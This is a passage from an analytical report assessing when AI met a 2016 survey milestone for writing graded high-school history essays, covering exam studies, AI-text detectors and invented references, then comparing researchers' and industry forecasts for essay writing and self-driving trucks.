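Current language models would probably pass many of these tests. They can usually recognise a BABEL essay as nonsense and say what is wrong with it, much as the machine in Turing's imagined examination could defend its choice of words. This is evidence of some understanding, but it comes from their answers about the text, not from their agreement with human marks. *Inside the Scorer* (2026) instead examines the internal workings of 25 models for evidence that the marking scheme controls the marks they give.

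Poor agreement is also weak evidence that a marker lacks understanding. The teachers in Page's study could all understand the essays, yet their marks correlated at only about 0.5. A language model might understand an essay and still disagree with the examiners because it marks more strictly or gives more weight to evidence than to style.

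## Writing essays that earn high grades

When a machine writes an essay and a teacher grades it, the grade is evidence about the machine. The strength of that evidence depends on what teachers can infer from a grade.

### What a teacher learns from a high grade

A teacher who gives a sixteen-year-old an A for an essay on whaling usually also concludes that the pupil probably knows other things about the industrial revolution, could defend the argument if questioned, and will write well about railways next term. She infers this from the essay and from what she knows about pupils, who read a few chapters, forget the exact words, and have to think to turn half-remembered facts into an argument.

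An A on a history essay would be much weaker evidence that a pupil can reason about history if the pupil had memorised a million essays. The teacher would first want to see the pupil answer a question unlike any in those essays. A language model is more like this pupil than an ordinary one, although it can't recite most of the text it learned from.

A's on many new questions show that a machine can produce good essays on demand, which is more than the 2016 survey required. Part of general intelligence is the ability to learn an unfamiliar subject from a few chapters, as the pupil did, and the A's are much weaker evidence that the machine could do that.

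### The Todai Robot and its assembled essays

The most determined attempt to get a machine through an essay exam before large language models was Japan's Todai Robot Project. Noriko Arai of the National Institute of Informatics (NII) led it from 2011, with the aim of passing the University of Tokyo ("Todai") entrance exam by 2021. Highlighting Japan (2016), a government magazine, calls the exam the hardest in the country. The robot was only software. In an interview published by NII, project member Miyao said the project chose an exam because different things are difficult for people and computers. Beating a professional at shogi, or Japanese chess, is far harder for a person than getting into the university, but computers could already beat professionals.

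Candidates first take a multiple-choice national test and then the university's own written papers. The world history paper includes an essay of up to about 600 Japanese characters, or roughly 250 English words. One practice question asked how new means of transport and communication prompted the colonisation of Asia and Africa and strengthened local nationalism. The answer had to use nine given terms, including "Suez Canal", "Morse code" and "Gandhi".

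Sakamoto, Matsumoto and colleagues (2017), in *FelisCatusZero*, described a program from NII and three universities that answered such questions as follows:

1. It read the required terms, the length limit and the period from the question.
2. It searched four school textbooks and a glossary for passages containing the terms.
3. It grouped the sentences it found by term, and scored each one by how much it seemed to belong in the answer.
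4. It took one sentence from each group and put the chosen sentences in chronological order.
5. It repeated this with other combinations, threw out any that were too long, and kept the one with the highest total score.

The result reads like a list of true statements. In one sample, the program wrote that the opening of the Suez Canal in 1869 encouraged the great powers to advance into Africa, and then that Germany obtained the rights to build the Baghdad Railway in 1899. It added that the railway "was only partially opened", which is correct but has little to do with colonisation or nationalism.

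An expert in world history marked the program's answers to four practice questions.

| Question | Program | Average student | Marks available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7.3 | 28 |
| 2 | 9 | 4.3 | 26 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.6 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 9.2 | 20 |
| Total | 26 | 25.4 | 94 |

The program, a narrow system, almost exactly matched the average score of students preparing for the exam, but that was only a little over a quarter of the marks, far from a high grade. The team also adjusted the program slightly after each question, so the four results don't come from one fixed system. The program copied its sentences from textbooks, so a plagiarism detector with those textbooks on file would have caught the copying.

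Arai made a bolder claim in a 2017 talk, transcribed in HOPE English's *Can a robot pass a university entrance exam*. She said that her robot had combined sentences from textbooks and Wikipedia "without understanding a thing" and still written a better essay than most students. The results on the four practice questions are better evidence that it wrote about as well as the average student than that it outdid most of them. But she was surely right that the program understood nothing, since it did little more than search, score and sort.

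The robot never passed the University of Tokyo's exam, but it finished in the top 20% of half a million candidates on the national test. Arai was more alarmed than pleased, and wanted to know how students could score lower than a machine that couldn't read. She gave thousands of them short textbook passages with easy questions. A third of junior high school students got one question wrong even though the passage stated the answer. She concluded that most students memorise knowledge without understanding it. If so, an average mark in a history exam shows less about a student's understanding than teachers tend to assume. A high mark may still show a good deal, since neither the program nor the typical student got one.

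Arai said on the podcast ACM ByteCast (2023) that her team's software for English and social sciences had been "very similar to ChatGPT", except that ChatGPT had more data. The resemblance is loose, because although both rely on statistics about text, her history program could only choose among existing sentences.

### How a language model produces an essay

A large language model composes its essay in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Its developers first train it to predict text, and the essay comes from running the predictions forward:

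1. In training, the model receives passages from an enormous collection of writing and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A procedure then adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model so that the token that really came next gets a slightly higher probability.
2. The developers train it further on instructions paired with good responses, and on judgements about which of two responses is better. This makes it likely to answer a question about whaling with an essay instead of, say, more exam questions.
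3. When a user asks for an essay, the model calculates probabilities for the first token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and has the model calculate again with that token included.
4. This continues until the software picks a special token that marks the end.

The probability of a whole essay of *n* tokens is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the question and everything written so far:

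*P*(essay | question) = *P*(*t*<sub>1</sub> | question) × *P*(*t*<sub>2</sub> | question, *t*<sub>1</sub>) × … × *P*(*t<sub>n</sub>* | question, *t*<sub>1</sub>, …, *t*<sub>*n*−1</sub>)

A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely words. The software raises each word's probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the essay so far ends "mill owners used whale oil to lubricate their", and the model gives "machinery" 60%, "spindles" 25% and "looms" 15%. At a temperature of 0.6, these become about 75%, 17.5% and 7.5%. Lowering the temperature makes the essay less varied but also less likely to contain mistakes.

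To predict the next word of a good essay well, a model has to keep track of where the essay is going. This is a reason to doubt critics who sometimes conclude that the model can't have an argument because none of these steps is explicitly for deciding on one. In 2025, Anthropic researchers examined the internal workings of one of the company's Claude models as it wrote rhyming verse, and found that it had identified candidate rhyme words before starting the line that would end with one of them. Many newer models also write pages of private notes before they answer, in which they can try an outline and reject it.

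The researchers who answered the 2016 survey left no record of how they imagined a machine would write the essay. But the question included a clause about plagiarism, which makes most sense if the obvious shortcut was to copy or stitch together existing text, as Arai's team was doing at the time. Language models already existed, but their prose became incoherent within a few sentences, and the transformer, the design behind today's models, did not appear until June 2017. Few respondents would have expected the essay to come from a general text predictor that nobody had built to write essays.

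### Grades from 2023

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published the model's results on a long list of exams. Several were Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for university credit and which are graded from 1 to 5. GPT-4 got a 5 in US history and a 4 in world history, but only a 2 in both English language and English literature, below the usual pass mark of 3. Between 78% and 92% of human candidates did better in literature. On the GRE, GPT-4 scored close to the maximum on the verbal section but only 4 out of 6 for writing.

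The history results are more relevant to the milestone, but they are not based on essays alone. In US history, two essays make up 40% of the exam, and the rest is multiple-choice and short-answer questions. OpenAI hired one or two experienced markers to grade the essays and had GPT-4 answer each question once, so a single weak answer could change a grade.

GPT-3.5, the older model behind the first version of ChatGPT, also got a 2 in both English exams, so the low grades are unlikely to be due to luck. A better explanation is that the history and English exams reward different things. History markers give separate points for a clear thesis, context and specific evidence, and a model trained on many textbooks can produce plenty of evidence. The literature exam requires close readings of a poem and a passage of fiction, where general statements about imagery and tone earn few points.

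Teachers graded AI essays more favorably in an experiment by Steffen Herbold and colleagues at the University of Passau, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2023. The team took 90 student essays on topics such as whether schools should teach cooperation or competition. For each topic, it had ChatGPT write one essay using GPT-3.5 and another using GPT-4. Then 111 German teachers rated essays on seven criteria, including logic, vocabulary and mastery of the language, on scales from 0 to 6. On average, they rated GPT-4's essays about a point above the students', with GPT-3.5's in between.

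Most of the student essays came from an online forum where people learning English asked for feedback, which gave ChatGPT an advantage. A fluent native speaker would also have outscored many of these students on vocabulary and grammar. But ChatGPT scored higher on logic and on how fully the essays covered the topic too, so language alone doesn't explain the result. The topics called for opinions more than facts, so graders had fewer facts to check than they would in history essays.

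Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading ran the most realistic test, published in *PLOS ONE* in 2024. They invented 33 psychology students and submitted GPT-4's unedited answers under their names to real take-home exams in five courses. Some exams asked for short answers and others for an essay. The markers, who didn't know about the experiment, raised no concern about 94% of GPT-4's submissions. On average, they marked GPT-4's work about half a grade band higher than that of real students.

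The same graders marked GPT-4's work and the students' work under the same rules, without knowing which work was GPT-4's. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that GPT-4 could earn high grades for written work above high school level. Students did better than GPT-4 only in the final-year course. The team suggested that its questions needed more abstract reasoning, but the experiment included only one such course, so the particular exam could also explain the result.

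In January 2023, the economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT a midterm from his labour economics course at George Mason University and graded its answers a D, knowing they were the machine's. He then bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would get A's on at least five of six of his exams by January 2029. Two months later, GPT-4 took the same midterm and got an A, to Caplan's surprise. One A could not settle the bet, and his questions call for a few sentences of economic reasoning, not a full essay. But Caplan had publicly bet money against AI getting A's, so the A he gave is more convincing than one from an enthusiast would have been.

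### Newer models and harder markers

Later models have done well on more demanding exams. In 2025, Andrew Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave eight final exams from the University of Maryland's law school to o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. Professors graded its answers as they graded their students' answers. It got three A-pluses, and its lowest grade was a B.

The University of Tokyo's entrance exam gave a more mixed result in 2026, when LifePrompt, a Japanese AI company, had three models take it. Hwang (2026) reports in *2년 전엔 탈락했는데…챗GPT, 도쿄대 입시 ‘수석 합격’ 점수 받아*, an article in the Korean newspaper *Dong-A Ilbo*, that the models could not search the web and that instructors from a large cram school marked the written answers to the standard they apply to real candidates. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2 Thinking, scored 452 out of 550 in the humanities exam, 18 marks more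 than the best human candidate. Two years earlier, GPT-4 had failed every version of the exam.

But The Straits Times' *ChatGPT passes Japan top universities’ entrance exams with highest scores* (2026) reports that ChatGPT scored only 25% on essay questions in subjects like world history. The markers thought the models were poor at choosing which information to include, constructing the text, and understanding what the question required. Arai's program had much cruder versions of the same weaknesses.

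The 25% figure can't be ChatGPT's score on the whole of its history and geography papers. Those papers carry 120 of the 550 marks, so ChatGPT would have lost 90 marks on them. It also lost about 12 in English, where it scored 90%, but it lost only 98 marks in the entire exam. The figure more likely refers to the long essay questions.

It is also hard to say how bad 25% is. On the four practice questions from 2017, students' average marks ranged from 17% to 46%. The questions and markers were different, but these averages show that 25% can be an ordinary result on this kind of essay. The machine's result shows that examiners found serious faults in its essays, but without students' marks on the same questions in 2026, it doesn't show that they would have preferred a typical student's essays.

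A second cram-school company tested newer versions of two of the models and the same GPT-5.2 on the day of the exam. Nagase's *【東進調査】 2026年東大二次試験、最新ＡＩが理三合格レベルを突破、９割に迫る。* (2026) reports that all three scored more than 80% on both the science and humanities papers, by the company's own marking scheme. In Japanese history, candidates have to explain old documents in historians' terms. The models finished their history answers in a minute or two and tended just to summarise the documents.

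Both companies sell AI-related services, so they had some reason to publicise high totals. They had less reason to invent a weakness in history, and they found similar ones separately. A good pupil learns that "explain what this edict shows about the period" calls for more than a paraphrase. The models do well on factual questions, so they evidently knew enough history to do better, but they misjudged what the examiner wanted. This could be partly due to their instructions. Telling the model how examiners award marks might have produced a much better essay, but neither company's published account describes such a test.

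Work on literary writing also suggests that instructions and training matter. In 2025, Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues asked people with graduate training in creative writing to compare short passages by human writers and AI models, each imitating a well-known author. The readers strongly preferred the human passages when the models were given only instructions and examples. When the team trained a model on an author's complete works, the readers preferred the model's passages. The readers therefore disliked how models write by default, which developers can change.

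### The 2016 wording, clause by clause

The survey question was about an essay "for a high-school history class". AP history fits that wording well because it is a high-school course with essays in its exam. The University of Tokyo's entrance exam also tests history from the school syllabus, but it is designed to distinguish among some of the strongest students in Japan, so a machine could do badly on it and still easily satisfy an ordinary class teacher.

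"High grades" is vaguer. In many American high schools an A is a common grade, so the standard may be lower than it sounds. One good essay would also satisfy the wording, though most people would expect the machine to succeed fairly often. "Would receive" implies that a teacher marks the essay in the normal way, unaware that a machine wrote it. If teachers knew, some would give it a zero for breaking the rules, however good the writing was.

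Grace and colleagues set a stricter standard in the caption to their chart of forecasts, much as they did in the paper's abstract. The caption describes every milestone on the chart, including the essay, as matching or surpassing "human expert/professional performance". By that standard, the essay would have to be at least as good as one by a professional historian.

The last clause, "pass plagiarism detectors", is the easiest to check if "plagiarism detectors" means what it did in 2016. Detectors then compared an essay with a large store of web pages, publications and earlier student work, and reported how much of the text matched. Language models mostly produce new sentences, so these detectors find few matches. In 2023, Mohammad Khalil and Erkan Er had ChatGPT write 50 essays and ran them through two widely used detectors. For 40 of the essays, no more than 20% of the text matched, and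 some matching is normal because essays share quotations, titles and stock phrases.

### Whether AI detectors count

Since 2023, companies that sell plagiarism detectors have added software that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. If a judge updates the clause to include this software, the verdict is much less clear, because the software has changed so quickly.

Early detectors of machine-written text were poor. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that recognised only 26% of machine-written text and mislabelled 9% of human-written text, and withdrew it six months later. That year, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native speakers taking an English exam. On average, the detectors labelled about 61% of the essays as machine-written. They made almost no such mistakes with essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors flagged predictable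 wording, and people writing in a second language use a smaller and more predictable vocabulary.

By 2025 the best detectors were far more accurate. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested several on nearly 2,000 human passages and on imitations by newer models. On longer texts, the best detector almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse. Some people can do nearly as well. Jenna Russell and colleagues asked five people who often use language models for writing to judge 300 articles, and the majority verdict was wrong on only one.

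Ordinary teachers do not seem to have this skill. *｢AIに"中学生らしく書いて"と指示｣教員が｢もう見抜けない｣とお手上げ* (Nishioka, 2026), a column in the Japanese business magazine *Toyo Keizai*, describes pupils who tell the AI to write like a middle-school student and teachers who say they can no longer spot the AI's writing. This is anecdotal, but it agrees with the result at Reading, where 94% of the AI submissions passed without comment. It also shows how much detection depends on the instructions the AI is given. A good detector may catch an essay in a model's default style, but the same model can often get past a teacher if a pupil asks it to sound less polished.

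The case for leaving AI detectors out is that the 2016 clause was meant to exclude copying, and an original essay by a machine isn't copied. An essay can also be excellent even if its style shows that a machine wrote it, just as a teacher may recognise a particular pupil's work without thinking it any worse. The case for including them is that an essay that "would receive high grades" must first be graded, and in many schools an essay that a detector flags now leads to a disciplinary meeting instead. This second argument depends on how schools respond to AI, and the survey gave respondents no information about that.

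### Invented sources and sameness

A language model produces references as it does any other text, by picking likely tokens, so a reference may have a plausible author, title and journal but not exist. William Walters and Esther Wilder checked 636 references in short papers that ChatGPT wrote in 2023 and found that 55% of those from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were invented. In late 2025, Jake Linardon and colleagues reported that a later model, GPT-4o, wrote literature reviews on mental health in which about a fifth of the 176 references did not exist.

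Whether invented references affect the milestone depends on the assignment. Many high-school history essays, including those written in exams, need no references. If the teacher requires a bibliography and checks it, one invented book should be enough to lose the high grade, and a pupil would also be in trouble for dishonesty. Models that search the web can now link to real sources, which makes invention less common but doesn't guarantee that a source supports the sentence citing it. The 2016 question didn't mention sources, so a strict reader would ignore the problem. It matters more when a grade is used to judge the writer, because a pupil who cites a book has normally at least seen it.

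Sameness is harder to notice because a teacher can't see it in a single essay. *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 paper by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, put open-ended requests to more than 70 language models. Thirty pupils asked for a metaphor about time would have produced more than two ideas, but when the team asked the models, most of the answers called time either a river or a weaver, even across different companies' models.

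Some of this seems to come from the later stage of training, in which developers reward the responses that people prefer. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He had people write argumentative essays alone, with a model trained only to predict text, or with a version of that model also trained on human feedback. Only the version trained on feedback made different people's essays more alike, though the other model was also less helpful.

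The survey asks about a single essay, so it doesn't account for how similar a model's essays are to each other. A teacher reading a whole class's essays would mark down the third one to call whale oil "the lifeblood of industry," even if the first earned marks for the phrase. Sameness also limits what a large number of high grades can show, because a hundred A's earned by one model on one question are closer to one success than to a hundred.

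### When the milestone was met

In the opening of his article, written in 2023, Alexander writes that AI started writing high-school essays "last year", but his table dates the milestone to 2023. Both dates are probably deliberate. He reports that his judges credited ChatGPT, released in November 2022, with five new milestones. The forecasts he lists for those five match other tasks in the table, such as answering factual questions and explaining moves in a game, not the essay. So ChatGPT could write essays in 2022, but apparently not ones that the judges thought would get high grades.

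Other readings of the wording give other dates.

| What the judge requires | Earliest date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A top lab could build the system within a year | 2021 | OpenAI had an early GPT-4 by August 2022 |
| Anyone can get a passable essay from a machine | November 2022 | Release of ChatGPT |
| A top grade in a high-school history exam with essays | March 2023 | GPT-4's AP results |
| High marks from examiners who don't know about the machine | Summer 2023 | The Reading experiment |
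| High marks, and undetected by the best AI detectors | Not shown | Detectors improved sharply by 2025 |
| The standard of a professional historian | Not shown | Examiners' criticisms in Tokyo |

The first row uses the survey's definition of feasible. If GPT-4 could write the essay, and OpenAI had an early version of the model in August 2022, then a leading lab came within a year of having such a system in the second half of 2021. Because the definition depends on what a lab could do, the date can be identified only in hindsight.

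A judge who sticks to the survey's description of the essay should accept March 2023 as the latest reasonable date for a public demonstration. The main weakness in the evidence for that date is that OpenAI's history grade included multiple-choice questions. The Reading experiment supplied most of the missing evidence within a few months, although its subject was psychology. Dates after 2023 depend on requirements that the survey question didn't contain, such as real references, a distinctive voice or the ability to fool software that hadn't been invented. Some of these would make a better test of writing than the survey's, but a judge who adds them should say so, because they change the milestone being dated.

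## How researchers' forecasts of the two milestones moved

Machine-learning researchers have forecast several times since 2016 when AI will be able to write a high-school essay and do a truck driver's job. AI Impacts ran its survey in 2016, 2022 and 2023 with nearly identical questions, and a team that included two members of the 2016 group ran a similar one in 2019. Companies and individual roboticists have also made public, dated forecasts about driving. Many of these forecasts can now be compared with what happened, but the survey forecasts depend heavily on the form of the question and on how the answers are combined.

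### From three answers to one date

The AI Impacts team splits its respondents at random into two halves. One half gets the "fixed-probabilities" framing, and estimates how many years it will take for the chance of success to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gets the "fixed-years" framing, and estimates the chance of success within 10, 20 and 50 years. Either way, each person supplies three points on a curve of probability rising over time. Grace and colleagues turned the 2016 answers into a single forecast in three steps, which the team also used in later surveys:

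1. They fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's three points. A gamma curve starts at zero and climbs towards 100%, and it has two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for its scale. The computer picks the pair that makes the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the points as small as possible.
2. They averaged the curves. If *F<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) is the probability on respondent *i*'s curve *t* years after the survey, the average for *N* respondents is [*F*<sub>1</sub>(*t*) + … + *F<sub>N</sub>*(*t*)] ÷ *N*.
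3. They reported the year in which the average reaches 50%.

If a respondent thinks the essay has a 10% chance of being feasible within 2 years, 50% within 7 and 90% within 15, a gamma curve can come within two percentage points of all three answers. Other answers fit less well, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't usually pass through three points. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) describes a respondent in 2023 who gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but whose fitted curve gave it a 99.98% chance. These distortions mostly average out, since the combined forecasts hardly changed when he used curves that pass through every point. Using the median of the curves instead of the mean had a large effect.

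The two framings often give different results, even though both are ways of asking about the same beliefs. In 2016, respondents in the fixed-probabilities half typically thought a machine had a 50% chance of composing a top-40 pop song within 10 years, while those in the fixed-years half typically gave it a 27.5% chance. For truck drivers, the halves agreed on a 50% chance within 10 years, according to AI Impacts. But the fixed-probabilities half expected the chance to reach 90% within 20 years, while the fixed-years half put it at 75% by then.

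Nobody knows which framing is more accurate, so the team gives them equal weight. The framing effect has persisted in larger samples. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Their forecasts gave HLMI, the point at which machines do every task better and more cheaply than people, an even chance of arriving within 17 years in one framing and 34 in the other.

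Asking about jobs instead of tasks changes the forecasts even more. In 2016, the average forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years, but it took 122 years to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation, although the two questions describe nearly the same achievement. This is another reason not to read much into how close the dates are for the essay, which is a task, and the truck driver, which is an occupation.

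### What the surveys found

| Survey | Milestone | Figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Essay | Even chance, published average | 9.6 years (2026) |
| 2016 | Essay | Even chance, median of fixed-probabilities answers | 7 years (2023) |
| 2016 | Truck driver | Even chance, published average | 2027 |
| 2016 | Truck driver | Even chance, median of fixed-probabilities answers | 10 years (2026) |
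| 2022 | Essay | Even chance, median answer | 3 years (2025) |
| 2023 | Essay | Change in even-chance forecast since 2022 | 1.2 years earlier |
| 2023 | Truck driver | Change in even-chance forecast since 2022 | 0.1 years later |

In 2016, researchers who had studied in different parts of the world gave similar forecasts for truck drivers. The average was 10.2 years for Asia, 10.6 for North America and 13.2 for Europe. For HLMI, the Asian and North American averages were 44 years apart. Researchers may have agreed more on truck driving because prototypes already existed.

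*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found that researchers surveyed in 2019 were more optimistic about several tasks, especially writing, than those surveyed in 2016. They gave a machine an even chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, compared with 2059 in the earlier survey. But the 2016 paper itself gave 2049, and the half of its respondents who were given fixed probabilities had a median answer of 30 years, or 2046. The extra decade probably comes from the method, since Zhang and colleagues took the median of the respondents' curve settings, while the 2016 team averaged the probabilities. Most of the shift towards earlier dates would remain either way.

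Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11. The essay forecast moved a little over a year earlier in the fixed-probabilities answers, though chance could explain a change of that size (*p* = 0.09). The truck-driver forecast barely moved, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 years later to 2.4 years earlier, so there is no clear shift in either direction. Forecasts for the other occupations moved earlier, by about 3 years for retail salespeople, 6 for surgeons and 22 for AI researchers.

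Respondents in the fixed-probabilities half gave numbers of years, not calendar dates. If the comparison used those numbers unadjusted, an unchanged answer means that the forecast date for truck drivers moved later by about 14 months, the time between the surveys. A likely reason is that trucks saw no advance in that period comparable to ChatGPT and GPT-4. Wording does not explain the result, because the AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire defines the automation of an occupation just as the 2016 one did.

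### Two dates from one survey

According to the 2016 paper, researchers expected machines to write high-school essays by 2026. Alexander, who used a different summary of the data, gives their forecast as 2023 and calls it "exactly right".

*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023), a post from the research group Rethink Priorities, lists the median answers of the fixed-probabilities half. For the essay they are 2, 7 and 15 years, as in the example above, and adding 7 to 2016 gives Alexander's date of 2023. The same calculation reproduces his dates for 30 of the other 31 tasks, all except the computer game StarCraft, so his dates almost certainly come from these medians.

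The published date of 2026 differs in that it includes the half of respondents who were asked about fixed years, whose forecasts tend to be later, and comes from an average of respondents' probability curves, which late forecasts can delay. Suppose three respondents put the chance of success within seven years at 80%, 50% and 5%. The middle respondent's even-chance date is seven years away, but the average probability by then is only 45%, so the average curve reaches 50% later.

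Neither date is wrong, but both are too imprecise to deserve much credit for accuracy. Forty-two people answered the essay question, and the median of seven years comes from about 21 of them. A 95% confidence interval for that median runs roughly from the sixth-lowest answer to the sixth-highest, which could easily cover a gap of three years. The typical respondent also gave a 10% chance of success by 2018 and a 90% chance by 2031, so success in 2020 or 2029 would have been well within what they expected.

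Judging the forecasts also requires deciding when the milestone was met. The Rethink Priorities post, published in early 2023, counted the essay as not yet achieved. To test this, a reader asked ChatGPT for a 1,200-word essay on the survey's own question about whaling and the industrial revolution. A history teacher she knew gave it a 5 on the British scale of 1 to 9, a strong pass but not a high grade. After OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, the post's author thought the new model met the standard. By the survey's definition of feasibility, the date could be as early as 2021. The forecast of 2023 would then be two years too late, and the published forecast five years too late.

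Judging all 32 tasks together gives a fairer test of the 2016 respondents. *Scoring forecasts* counted ten tasks as achieved by February 2023, and the respondents had expected about nine by then. It also calculated their Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of each event and its outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. The respondents scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected everything to take one and a half times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything sooner by the same factor.

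The 2016 forecasts were therefore about right on the overall pace of progress. The evidence that respondents knew which tasks would come first is weaker. Randomly swapping the forecasts between tasks gave a worse score of 0.31, but the post reports only one shuffle, and a different one might have scored closer to 0.21.

### The survey before ChatGPT

The 2022 survey took place in the summer, before ChatGPT came out in November. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that a machine could write a good essay by 2025. OpenAI already had an early GPT-4 by August, so the task as the survey defined it was probably feasible while people were still responding. The researchers surveyed in 2022 had six more years of evidence than those surveyed in 2016, including GPT-3, and still gave a later date.

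Their forecasts for other tasks were also too late. Alexander lists nine tasks that machines had done by mid-2023, when he wrote, all sooner than the 2022 respondents expected. For eight of the nine, the respondents had given less than a 10% chance of success that early. Machines had already done some of the tasks before the survey. A program called Pluribus beat leading professionals at poker in 2019, which Alexander's judges accepted as meeting the poker milestone, but the 2022 respondents forecast that milestone for 2027.

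This might only mean that people assumed nobody would ask them about something machines could already do. Alexander also looked at five tasks that his judges thought ChatGPT had achieved, which was released after the survey closed. Respondents thought these tasks were between four and ten years away, but the right answer was about three months. That assumption can't explain the error, although few respondents could have known what OpenAI was about to release.

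The 2022 respondents were also bad at judging which tasks machines would master first. Alexander reports a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between the predicted and actual orders, so the predicted order accounts for at most about 4% of the variation in the actual one. Respondents in both years expected the game Angry Birds to be among the first tasks solved, but it was still unsolved when he wrote. Most of the 32 tasks were also unsolved then, so the correlation could change as more are solved.

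### A fixed distance into the future

Alexander's explanation is that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds right for a task of that difficulty, such as three for an easy one and five to ten for a harder one, rather than working out a date. If people do this every time they are asked, the forecast date gets later as the years pass. He compares this to Platt's law, the observation that forecasts always seem to put human-level AI about 30 years away.

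The first two AI Impacts surveys were six years apart. If respondents had been estimating a real date and had learned nothing new, their forecasts would have stayed the same. If they had kept placing each milestone the same number of years away, the forecasts would have moved six years later. The forecast for the median task moved three years later, halfway between the two. The forecast for the essay moved two years later, from 2023 to 2025, so the expected wait fell from seven years to three. Respondents in 2022 recognised that machines were getting closer to writing a good essay but underestimated how close they were.

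A forecast date can also move back for good reasons. In 2016, the median respondent expected a machine to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by late 2021. Since no machine could do this by 2022, the next group had to choose a later date. The fixed-distance explanation is much more convincing for poker, where the forecast moved back by eight years even though a machine had already succeeded.

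The explanation does not fit the HLMI forecasts well. The even-chance date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, so the distance to it shrank by about one year per year. Respondents may have been repeating a familiar date instead of a familiar distance, or the effects of new information may have happened to cancel out. In the 2023 survey, the date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

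These comparisons are also mostly between different people. Only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had taken part in 2016. Zhang and colleagues surveyed the original respondents again in 2019 and could match the answers of 49 of them. Their combined even-chance date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, a 14-year delay in a little over three years. This could be chance in such a small group, but it suggests that a person's forecast can move by far more than the time that has passed.

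### Dated promises about driving

The best-known forecasts about driving came from people who were selling the technology. In August 2016, Ford said it would have cars without steering wheels or pedals in a ride-hailing service by 2021. A month later, Lyft's president, John Zimmer, wrote that self-driving cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. Neither forecast came true, and Ford closed Argo AI, its self-driving partner, in 2022.

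Elon Musk has made the longest series of such promises.

| Date | What Musk expected of Tesla's cars | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Complete autonomy | About two years |
| October 2016 | A drive from Los Angeles to New York with no human touching the controls | End of 2017 |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 |
| July 2020 | Basic functionality for Level 5 | End of 2020 |
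| January 2022 | Full self-driving safer than a human driver | End of 2022 |
| July 2025 | A ride service within reach of about half the US population | End of 2025 |

Tesla met none of these deadlines. They fit the fixed-distance pattern better than the researchers' forecasts do, because Musk always put full autonomy between a few months and two years away. But unlike the anonymous survey respondents, he had a financial reason to predict early dates. Tesla began selling its self-driving package in 2016, before the software existed, and customers would have had less reason to pay for something ten years off. His promises are therefore poor evidence of what well-informed people believed about driving.

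### Brooks's dated predictions

Rodney Brooks made his predictions partly in reaction to promises of this kind. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he has publicly scored it every January since. Many entries give a year before which he thought something would not happen. These are easy to check, but they can be wrong only if the event happens sooner.

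He wrote that a driverless taxi service in a major American city, with set pick-up points and limits on weather and time of day, would come no earlier than 2022. His earliest dates were 2025 for similar services in ten major cities and 2032 for a service that picks people up and drops them off wherever they like, even if only within a restricted area.

The ten-city prediction has held, since Waymo did not reach its tenth city until 2026. The first prediction is arguable, because the service Waymo opened to the public around Phoenix in 2020 was mainly in the suburbs. The third looks wrong by most of a decade, because Waymo's passengers in San Francisco and other cities already choose their own destinations within the service area, though the car sometimes stops a short walk away.

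Brooks disputes this kind of reading, arguing in his recent scorecards that the meaning of "self-driving" has changed. In 2018, he writes, it meant a car that would get to its destination without further human input, but companies now use it for cars with an empty driver's seat and people helping remotely. He did write "driverless" in his 2018 list, but the prediction was about a taxi service, and that service now exists. He was much more accurate than Musk about how slowly the technology would spread, but too pessimistic about how well it would work within a limited area.

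### Errors in opposite directions

People mostly expected the driving milestone too early, while researchers in 2022 expected the essay milestone too late. Forecasters may overestimate machines in the physical world and underestimate them with language. The 2016 survey provides some support for this, since *Scoring forecasts* found that text generation and coding had progressed faster than respondents expected, and robotics and game playing more slowly.

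The evidence from driving is weaker than it seems, because most of the bad forecasts came from companies. In 2016, the researchers gave an even chance that truck drivers' work could be automated by 2026 or 2027. In late 2026, a small number of driverless trucks haul freight in Texas, but they still can't do everything the job involves. The forecast was probably too early, though by much less than Musk's, and events given an even chance by a certain date should fail to happen by then half the time. The typical fixed-probabilities respondent expected the chance to reach 90% in 2036.

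Part of the difference may come from the evidence forecasters had. By 2016, cars had been driving themselves in public for years, usually with a person ready to take over, and it was easy to mistake a good demonstration for a nearly finished product. Programs could not yet write a coherent page, and there was no series of gradually improving school essays to extrapolate from. In 2022, the best evidence about essays was a model that OpenAI had not yet released, so most respondents were judging by outdated systems.

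## Whether success at one task predicts success at others

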